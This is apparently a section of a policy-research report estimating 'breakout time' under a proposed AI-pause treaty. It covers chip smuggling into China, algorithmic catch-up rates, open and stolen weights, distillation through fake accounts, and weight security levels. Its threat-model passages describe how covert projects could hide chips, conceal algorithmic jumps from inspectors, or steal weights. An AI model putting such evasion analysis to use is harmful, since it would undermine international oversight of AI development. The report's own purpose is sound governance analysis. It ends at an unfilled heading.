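Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock at the time and about a third of the AI computing power in China.

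Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. One estimate starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia inventoried the company's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

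The researchers reduced the total to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100e. The second estimate, the number of sellers in China's grey market multiplied by the volume each handles, is about 700,000.

The estimate depends most on how detected diversion is scaled up to a total, which is largely a guess. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators have detected 25% of the diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Grey-market listings provide a separate, rough check. In 2024 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s.

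C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China by routes that included universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. In November 2026, three years after Megaspeed was founded, the United States barred the company from buying advanced AI chips, according to Digital Journal's *Megaspeed* (2026).

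Epoch AI's central estimate, 3% of the world's stock, is twice the top of the range that Plan A gives for a covert project. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval, about 1.3%, is close to the top of that range. Some of the smuggled chips are no longer secret, but subtracting every publicly alleged case still leaves about 380,000 H100e, or 1.7%.

Smuggled chips differ from a hidden stockpile, however. Selling them is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them openly. Many orders are for a few hundred chips, so a government would have to collect them from many owners for a covert project. The smugglers also had at least two years and faced weaker controls than those proposed in Plan A, which would put inspectors inside China as well as at its borders.

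But Plan A relies on customer records to trace chips outside the largest data centres, and smuggling makes those records unreliable. The records in the Supermicro case lead to a front company, and Megaspeed's lead to data centres in Malaysia. If the United States and China signed a deal now, they would start their count without knowing who holds several hundred thousand chips, and the Chinese government would be better placed than American inspectors to find them.

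If a covert project could hide 3% of the scenario's 200 million H100e, it would have six million and would need four to seven years to do a year of the world's research. That is still slow enough for a pause to be useful, but Plan A's pause at top-expert AI is meant to last about that long. The paper's range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the hidden share looks optimistic unless enforcement becomes much stricter than it has been.

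Current practice falls short of all three of Barnett and Scher's conditions. Smugglers bring chips into China. Equipment for chip factories has also reached China, and in February 2026 the American government fined Applied Materials $252 million for sending $126 million worth of it there through a Korean subsidiary, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese customers can generally rent chips located abroad through the cloud without breaking American rules, and Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its smuggling estimate.

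Chinese companies have also bought chips through subsidiaries in other countries. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, calls this a gap in enforcement and reports a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many of the subsidiaries are. American guidance lets companies that bought restricted hardware without a licence keep using it until further notice.

These leaks partly reflect a lack of will. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as divided between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing its controls firmly, and predicts a middle course. An agreement that both countries considered vital would presumably get more inspectors and heavier penalties. China, now the main destination for leaked chips, would also have a reason to stop them from reaching countries outside the deal.

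A country with no chip factories and far less money than China would struggle to smuggle as much. But if it did obtain 660,000 H100e and used them together, it could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 44 days. Barnett and Scher's argument is therefore strongest for superintelligence, which an outsider could build only with a large and lasting supply of chips, and weakest for dangers that a single training run could create.

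## Algorithmic progress that keeps shortening the interval

A dangerous training run would take 44 days on 660,000 smuggled H100e. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the same chips would need only about 15 days in one year and five days in two years.

### How methods and data replace compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as an efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute a capability needs. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by this gain gives its effective compute, which is what developers using the old methods would have had to spend:

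effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Much of the gain may come from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review by Anson Ho, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs differ too little to explain that. The training data has changed more. Developers used to train on uncurated web pages, and now they filter the text heavily and generate new examples of the tasks they care about.

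Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger language model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore helps only those who can use a stronger model, and it does not on its own produce a capability that no model has yet.

### Catching up and moving ahead

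MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, distinguishes catch-up algorithmic progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Frontier progress is how much further the strongest models advance because of better methods, for a given growth in compute.

Anyone with release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute can measure catch-up directly. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing the result of something that never happened, such as a developer in 2012 spending a 2023 budget on 2012 methods. Researchers estimate that result by training models of several sizes with the old methods and extrapolating.

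Catch-up is probably faster than frontier progress because followers can learn from the leading model's outputs, know that the goal is achievable, and may have read how the leader did it. Frontier progress could still matter a lot if extra compute brings diminishing returns there, since developers would then need better methods to advance at all.

The rate to use depends on the endpoint and on whether anyone has reached it. Once one model can give useful help with a mass-casualty weapon, the compute others need to build an equivalent starts to fall at the catch-up rate. The same will apply to automated AI research after the first laboratory achieves it. A catch-up rate of 60-fold a year helps estimate how soon a follower could match a leader that has stopped, but not how soon a covert project could build the first superintelligence, because no one has built one yet.

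### Estimates of the yearly rate

The standard historical figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a statistical model that relates a language model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it learned from and the year it was released. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

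MIRI's estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some of the gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmark tests. For each of twelve scores on the index, Scher found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through those points is the catch-up rate for that score.

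The compute needed for a given score falls 16-fold a year at the median rate, and 57-fold at a weighted average that gives more influence to scores with more data. At these rates, it would halve every two to three months.

The twelve lines range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest covers only seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a huge amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, but that drop doesn't reflect a tenfold improvement in methods during that week. Without this line, Scher's own weights give an average of about 25-fold a year.

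One reader suspected that the result depended entirely on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44-fold and the same median of 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba give a similar rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute and scored higher, which is equivalent to about 40-fold a year. Part of the higher score came from post-training, but the two models were about equal before it.

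The same reader raised two stronger objections. Developers of newer models are more likely to have trained them for the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. A small new model may therefore match an older model's score without matching its ability on real work.

The other objection is that a model trained to reason at length before answering can score well after little training partly because it uses more compute on each answer. Scher replies that this hardly matters for catastrophic risk because the cost per task is usually small, and cites an experiment in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. That is a good reply if the actor wants help with one weapon, but a weaker one if it wants to automate AI research, because it would have to run very many copies of the model and each would take up more of its chips.

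Scher's overall estimate, after allowing for other evidence, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026. The critical reader disagreed only slightly, predicting about 13-fold, and agreed that threefold is too low an estimate for catch-up.

Epoch AI's review gives several reasons why published estimates of this kind vary so widely, with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies often keep their training compute secret. Models soon reach the top scores on most benchmarks, so few tests cover a long period, and many trend lines are based on a handful of models. More elaborate statistical methods need less data for each score but depend on doubtful assumptions. One of Ho's own papers assumed that all laboratories were equally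 efficient at any given date, and a critic showed that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, but Ho warns that it might change with "what I had for breakfast". Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete and estimated 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. For catch-up, the most reasonable central figure seems to be between tenfold and 20-fold, but a planner could not safely rule out threefold or 60-fold.

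The price of using AI is falling at a similar speed, so it is easily confused with training requirements. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the underlying figure, a fall of about 47% a quarter since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

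These are prices for running a finished model, and they also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. A developer can also lower the price by training a small model for longer, which does not reduce the training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year. It attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, after looking only at open models to limit the effect of competition and dividing out cheaper hardware. The 13-fold figure therefore should not be used in a breakout estimate as the rate of progress in training efficiency, although cheaper running helps an actor that already has the weights.

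### What the rates do to breakout time

Suppose someone has already reached a dangerous capability with 10^27 FLOP. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the time until 10^24 FLOP is enough is

ln(1,000) / ln(r)

The table gives this time for four rates. It also shows the breakout time of an actor with 10,000 H100e, who would need about eight years to reach the capability with the original methods.

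| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Breakout time if the actor starts after one year | Breakout time if the actor starts after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 2.6 years | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 290 days | 29 days |
| 16-fold | 2.5 | 6 months | 11 days |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 48 days | 19 hours |

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take this actor about three days. MIRI's draft treaty would allow runs up to that size, so by then a project could reproduce the capability without exceeding the limit.

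The higher rates are much less certain over such a large reduction in compute. Nine of the twelve lines in Scher's analysis cover thirteen months or less, and nobody knows whether developers could sustain a 60-fold annual rate until they had cut the compute needed by a factor of a thousand. Shorter forecasts are less uncertain. Even at the median rate of 16-fold a year, one year into a pause, a site that looked harmless at the start would be six months from the capability.

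This assumes that the actor can use the new methods and that somebody is still discovering them.

### Whether discoveries need large experiments

A pause could slow algorithmic progress without any rule against research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues model this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the efficiency of current methods, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra compute helps, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.

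Halving the growth of compute would therefore also halve the growth of capability. Adding human researchers to the equation barely changes this. If compute growth halved while staff numbers kept rising, growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete would fall by about 45%.

A stricter pause might stop the growth of research compute altogether. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI in which λ/β is about 0.95, staff account for 67% of the research input and their number grows 1.6-fold a year. With frozen compute, efficiency would then grow at

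0.95 × 0.67 × ln(1.6) ≈ 0.30 a year

which is a gain of about 1.35-fold. A thousandfold saving would take about 23 years at that rate, compared with 6.3 years at threefold. The real figure would be somewhat shorter because progress would take time to slow down. If the pause also froze staff numbers, progress would keep slowing towards zero.

The calculation is encouraging for a pause, but it rests on an equation that nobody has tested under a freeze. It also describes progress in general rather than catch-up, and followers can keep catching up by distilling the strong models that already exist. A pause that limits only the largest training runs would let companies fill their data centres with smaller experiments, so E could keep growing.

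Some useful research needs very little hardware. In a contest called the nanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, as quickly as they can. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how original research on the contest's code in October 2024 led to Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights, which cut the training time by 21%.

Small experiments can mislead, however. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Conversely, Ho thinks reasoning training, which works on larger models, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so researchers who could train only small models might have tried it and given up.

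*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested how much efficiency gains depend on scale by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating those results to 10^23 FLOP suggests a combined gain of over 20,000-fold from the move to modern Transformers.

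A more careful calculation in the same work accounts for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023. The ICML version attributes close to 90% of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Progress for small models has therefore been far slower than the usual estimates imply. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result for large models is extrapolated by a factor of 100,000, and they did not cover improvements in data or post-training.

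If the pattern holds, much of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from a few old ideas that yield larger gains as developers scale up. Freezing the size of training runs would then stop those gains from growing, and a covert project with few chips would benefit less from each new method than a large company would. Better data could still help such a project. Ho notes that capabilities improved during the year before the review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

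### AI systems that do the research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility that AI systems could do the research themselves, which would be one way around a shortage of experiments and staff. The number of researchers could then grow as fast as chips could run them, and better methods would let the same chips run more. According to Ho's review, this process would feed on itself only if doubling all the research done so far more than doubled efficiency. Estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

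Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper the agents had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of the method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a similar limit. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, the agents improved on the starting point but did not invent a fundamentally new method.

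The wider record shows no obvious acceleration either. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, tracked efficiency records in seven fields, including image recognition, chess and data compression. Two of the series include contributions from language models, but no series had clearly sped up by August 2026.

These results seem at odds with reports from inside the companies, but the two kinds of evidence need not conflict. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol carried out Luna's post-training from a fairly vague instruction, and OpenAI's researchers use Sol at every stage of development. Anthropic puts the human share of decisions about research direction at a single-digit percentage. Both companies have an interest in impressing investors, but their reports could still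 be consistent with these results because running a known training procedure is a different task from inventing one. Catching up often requires only running a known procedure.

A covert project trying to reproduce an existing capability could therefore already get a lot of help from AI, while one trying to build the first superintelligence would get less for now. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the relevant skills are also getting harder to measure, so the October results may soon be out of date.

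Full automation might not remove every delay. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. Ho leans against an explosive acceleration because of limits on compute, but gives about a 15% chance to a gain of five orders of magnitude in a single year. That would cut a requirement of 10^27 FLOP to 10^22, which 16 H100e could finish in 18 days.

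### Whether a ban on research would hold

Scher and colleagues conclude that limiting chips alone is not enough, and their draft treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They say such bans are normally a bad idea. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

They think governments could enforce it, partly because, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

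This would probably catch a large company that carried on as before, but it would work less well against a small group that never trained anything in a monitored data centre. AI agents also weaken the argument from small numbers, because if they can do the engineering for a research project, a few scientists can do what used to take a team.

A ban aimed at algorithms would also miss improvements in training data, which account for most of the gain if Ho is right. Making training data is a big business, and one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. To restrict that data, officials would have to distinguish examples that improve a customer-service model from examples that make a frontier model more capable, and many examples would do both.

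A ban also cannot undo the publication of existing research. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute, probably with some help from distillation. The methods behind such models are now public, and a violator could keep applying them with more chips or better data without discovering anything new.

Even an imperfect ban would slow progress. One critic of Plan A expected such rules to halve the usual pace at best. The thousandfold fall would then take 12.6 years instead of 6.3 at the threefold rate, and 3.4 years instead of 1.7 at the 60-fold rate. Whether the delay is worth the loss of scientific freedom depends on which rate is closer to the truth.

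It would also help to halt development before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI research. Scher and colleagues propose this because governments would otherwise have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones.

### Gradual decline and sudden advances

If the compute needed fell exactly threefold every year, governments would have plenty of warning. They could publish a schedule that lowered the minimum size of the sites they monitor by two-thirds each year. But Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. One H100 running for a year at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would need only that much in about ten years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or in about four years if it fell 16-fold.

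Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, according to Epoch AI. If a site with 100,000 H100e needed 290 days for a dangerous training run, a gain as large as the Transformer's would cut that to 40 days, and a tenfold gain would cut it to 29.

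Other governments might not notice such a method. They can track the average rate of algorithmic progress by testing public models, but a covert project that found such a method would have good reason to keep it secret. Inspectors who had correctly counted the project's chips would then believe they had most of a year when they had about a month.

Algorithmic jumps have usually been less abrupt in practice than on paper. If the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, developers gained most of it over the years it took them to build larger data centres. A compute overhang would remove that delay, because the hardware needed to use a new method at full scale would already exist when someone found it.

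Scher and colleagues also worry about ways of building AI other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks that all current frontier models depend on. A successful alternative might need far less compute. The estimated rates wouldn't help anyone foresee this, because they all come from deep learning models.

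## Released and stolen weights as a head start

Better methods reduce the compute required for a new training run. An actor with a copy of a capable model can skip most of that run, so the basic formula for breakout time counts only the training that remains.

### What a copy of the weights saves

Suppose a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP to train, and nine-tenths of that goes into a general model that anyone can download. An actor with 100,000 H100e would need 290 days to do all the training itself, but only 29 days if it started from the downloaded model.

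Actors with few chips save much more time by starting from released weights. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100e outside a monitored site. Repeating the training run on that much hardware with the same methods would take about 29 years, while downloading the weights takes hours.

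The weights also reflect work not included in the FLOP count. Moonshot had to collect and filter the training data, run experiments and throw away the failures. Anyone who has the weights benefits from this work, even without knowing how Moonshot did it.

Developers build on their own weights in the same way. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's October model has the same base as Kimi K3, released in July, and differs mainly in its post-training. Anyone who downloaded K3 in the summer had that base, but not Moonshot's improved training software or its practice tasks in hundreds of fields.

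Published weights rarely come with the full recipe used to train them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. A skilled team can modify an open-weight model, but to train a stronger one from scratch, it would have to work out much of the recipe for itself.

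Anyone who has the weights also needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so it takes 18 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold one copy. A small group could rent that many, or keep part of the model in cheaper memory and wait longer for answers.

Automated research needs far more hardware. Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If somebody published the weights of an automated researcher tomorrow, American companies could run many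 more copies of it than anyone else.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are roughly three to eight months behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The estimates vary mostly because they are based on different tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

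The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so launch-day figures understate the usual lag. Those figures were 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, and 64 for K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from January to late May 2026, which gives four months. It counts an open model as having caught up if the closed model is not significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model has to score higher, the average becomes six months.

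Mozilla finds that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open one.

The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, 2.2 months behind. The model was also about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. But CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, put the model eight months behind, using tests it had committed to in advance, some of them unpublished.

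On a well-known public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished test of converting programs from one language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public tests.

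Governments have paid most attention to hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, the model matched closed models that were four months older. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on hacking, and by six months overall.

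By October, however, the best open model was six to seven months behind on hacking, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Barry identifies that model as GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These figures come from a different set of tests, so they don't prove that the gap has widened again.

| Source | Open model or period | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
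|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Average, January–May 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Five fields | 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

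A model that is only a few months behind the best can be much less capable. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The best closed models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could take over the target, while K3 managed none. In a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

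All these comparisons leave out the laboratories' unreleased models, so the true gap is larger. CAISI's tests are probably a better guide to real work than the public ones. But a government planning for a breakout should also consider the three-month figure, because under that estimate the violator starts from a better position.

This lag is a raw lead in Gan's sense, and a downloader could take much longer to catch up. Suppose the leading company has 20 times as much research compute as the downloader. Four months of the company's work would take the downloader about 18 months under Gan's equation, or about 33 months if research speeds up fivefold with every tenfold increase in compute. Published methods would shorten both times.

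### Why a release cannot be recalled

A company that keeps its weights private can watch how people use the model, ban a user, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. People can copy the files, share them, run them on private machines and remove the safeguards.

Each record-setting release therefore raises the level from which anyone with enough hardware can start. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, that level rose to roughly that of the best public closed model at the beginning of September. It would stay there even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then deleted all their models.

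Released weights limit how much a pause can achieve by controlling the leading laboratories. A covert project, or a country that refused to sign the agreement, can start from the best model anyone has published instead of training its own. Inspectors can't lengthen that part of the breakout time, but they can still limit the chips needed to go further.

### Theft

An actor who steals a closed model gains only its lead over open models. On Raschka's index, a thief who took Claude Fable 5.2 in December would gain about three months over someone who downloaded K3.1 Pro. Stealing an unreleased model would give a bigger head start. As open models get closer to the frontier, thieves gain less.

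Model weights are much easier to copy than to produce. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about three hours.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should hold against criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 against routine operations by leading state agencies, and level 5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

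To reach level 3, a company has to keep its weights on a few closely controlled systems, limit which employees can access them, and look for insiders who might steal them. The highest levels require much stricter isolation from outside networks, and RAND expected level 5 to take years of work. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for its stronger models in May 2025 aimed to stop criminal groups but did not cover the most capable state attackers.

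States are also the thieves that matter most for breakout time, because a state could have a data centre ready to run many copies of the stolen model. A criminal gang would still need to find somewhere to run them.

Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. This is the best-known leak of model weights, and it involved no break-in. That leak was public, but an intelligence agency that stole weights would try to keep the theft secret. If it succeeded, other governments would continue to estimate its country's breakout time from a weaker model than the one it had.

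Better security may conflict with deterrence. Barnett and Scher point out that if countries restrain one another by threatening sabotage, their AI projects must be secure enough to keep weights away from terrorists but open enough for rival states to monitor and attack. A laboratory that reached level 5 would be much harder to sabotage, as well as to steal from.

### Distillation as a substitute for stealing

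A developer that can't get a model's weights can turn to distillation and train its own model on the stronger one's answers.

The training can be cheap. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each, and trains a model that uses 30 billion parameters for every token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP

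Sixteen H100e could do that in a little over three days. The calculation assumes the developer already has a good model to train, which open weights supply.

The result is an imperfect copy, because the new model learns only what the collected answers show, and a small model may not be able to learn all of that. The company that owns the stronger model can also notice the traffic and close the accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers.

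The effect of a pause depends largely on whether the strongest models stay on sale. If they do, followers can keep learning from them after the leader has stopped, which is partly why the follower in Gan's model starts so quickly. Withdrawing the models would stop followers from collecting more answers, but they would keep the ones they had saved. If the stronger model has open weights, its owner can't see or prevent the copying.

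### The case for releasing weights

Open weights allow uses that closed models support poorly. AISI notes that organisations can run an open model without sending data to its developer, and adapt it to their own work. The developer can't later change or withdraw the model. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, is possible only with access to the weights.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. It also fears that a few companies could control access to AI, as one company once tried to control access to the web. The same worry applies to a pause, which could leave the strongest models with the few companies that already had them.

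Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

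AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers can get similar abilities without the safeguards. This time helps only if defenders can act within four to seven months.

Recent evidence is mixed. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, so a faster update process would have removed that opportunity. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes many serious vulnerability disclosures in October that heavily strained the people who respond to them, but suggests that this may be a sign that the system is working.

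Shared defence suits software because a company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day. Barnett and Scher doubt that investing in defence would work against biological weapons, which they consider much easier to make than to defend against. The argument from shared defence is therefore strong for a model that finds software flaws but weak for one that could help design a biological virus.

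### Which releases shorten breakout time

A release shortens breakout time if it gives actors a better starting point than they already had. Amazon's release of Ergo probably shortened it very little. When Amazon published the weights on 1 December, K3.1 Pro had been available for four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's index, 337 against 323. Some American organisations may prefer a domestic model, but someone planning a breakout would have no reason to care where the weights came from.

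However, an overall score can miss a model's strength in one field. A model that is weaker overall could still be the best open model for biology, and its release would then shorten the breakout time to a weapon without affecting automated research. Developers have to test for each endpoint before they release a model.

K3.1 Pro did raise the level of capability available in open models. If Moonshot had kept the weights private, that would have delayed the increase only until another developer released an equally capable open model. Withholding weights therefore helps most when a model is far ahead of every open one, or when competitors withhold theirs too. Few rules currently encourage developers to do so. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers some closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones so far, according to The Next Web. Mozilla reports that Washington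 debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

A short delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights gives outsiders time to test it, but little time to prepare. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on the 23rd, which left defenders four days to act on them.

Developers can also weaken a dangerous skill before releasing a model. Maier reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. Maier adds that nobody outside Moonshot could check its test results until the weights were out, and by then it was too late to recall the model.

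Publishing a frontier model's training data and code helps a different set of actors, those with enough chips to use them. A group with sixteen chips could do little with them because it would have too little computing power for the training run. A cloud company or a government with 100,000 idle chips could save the months it would otherwise spend working out how to train the model, which may be a large part of its breakout time.

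## Safeguards that fine-tuning can remove

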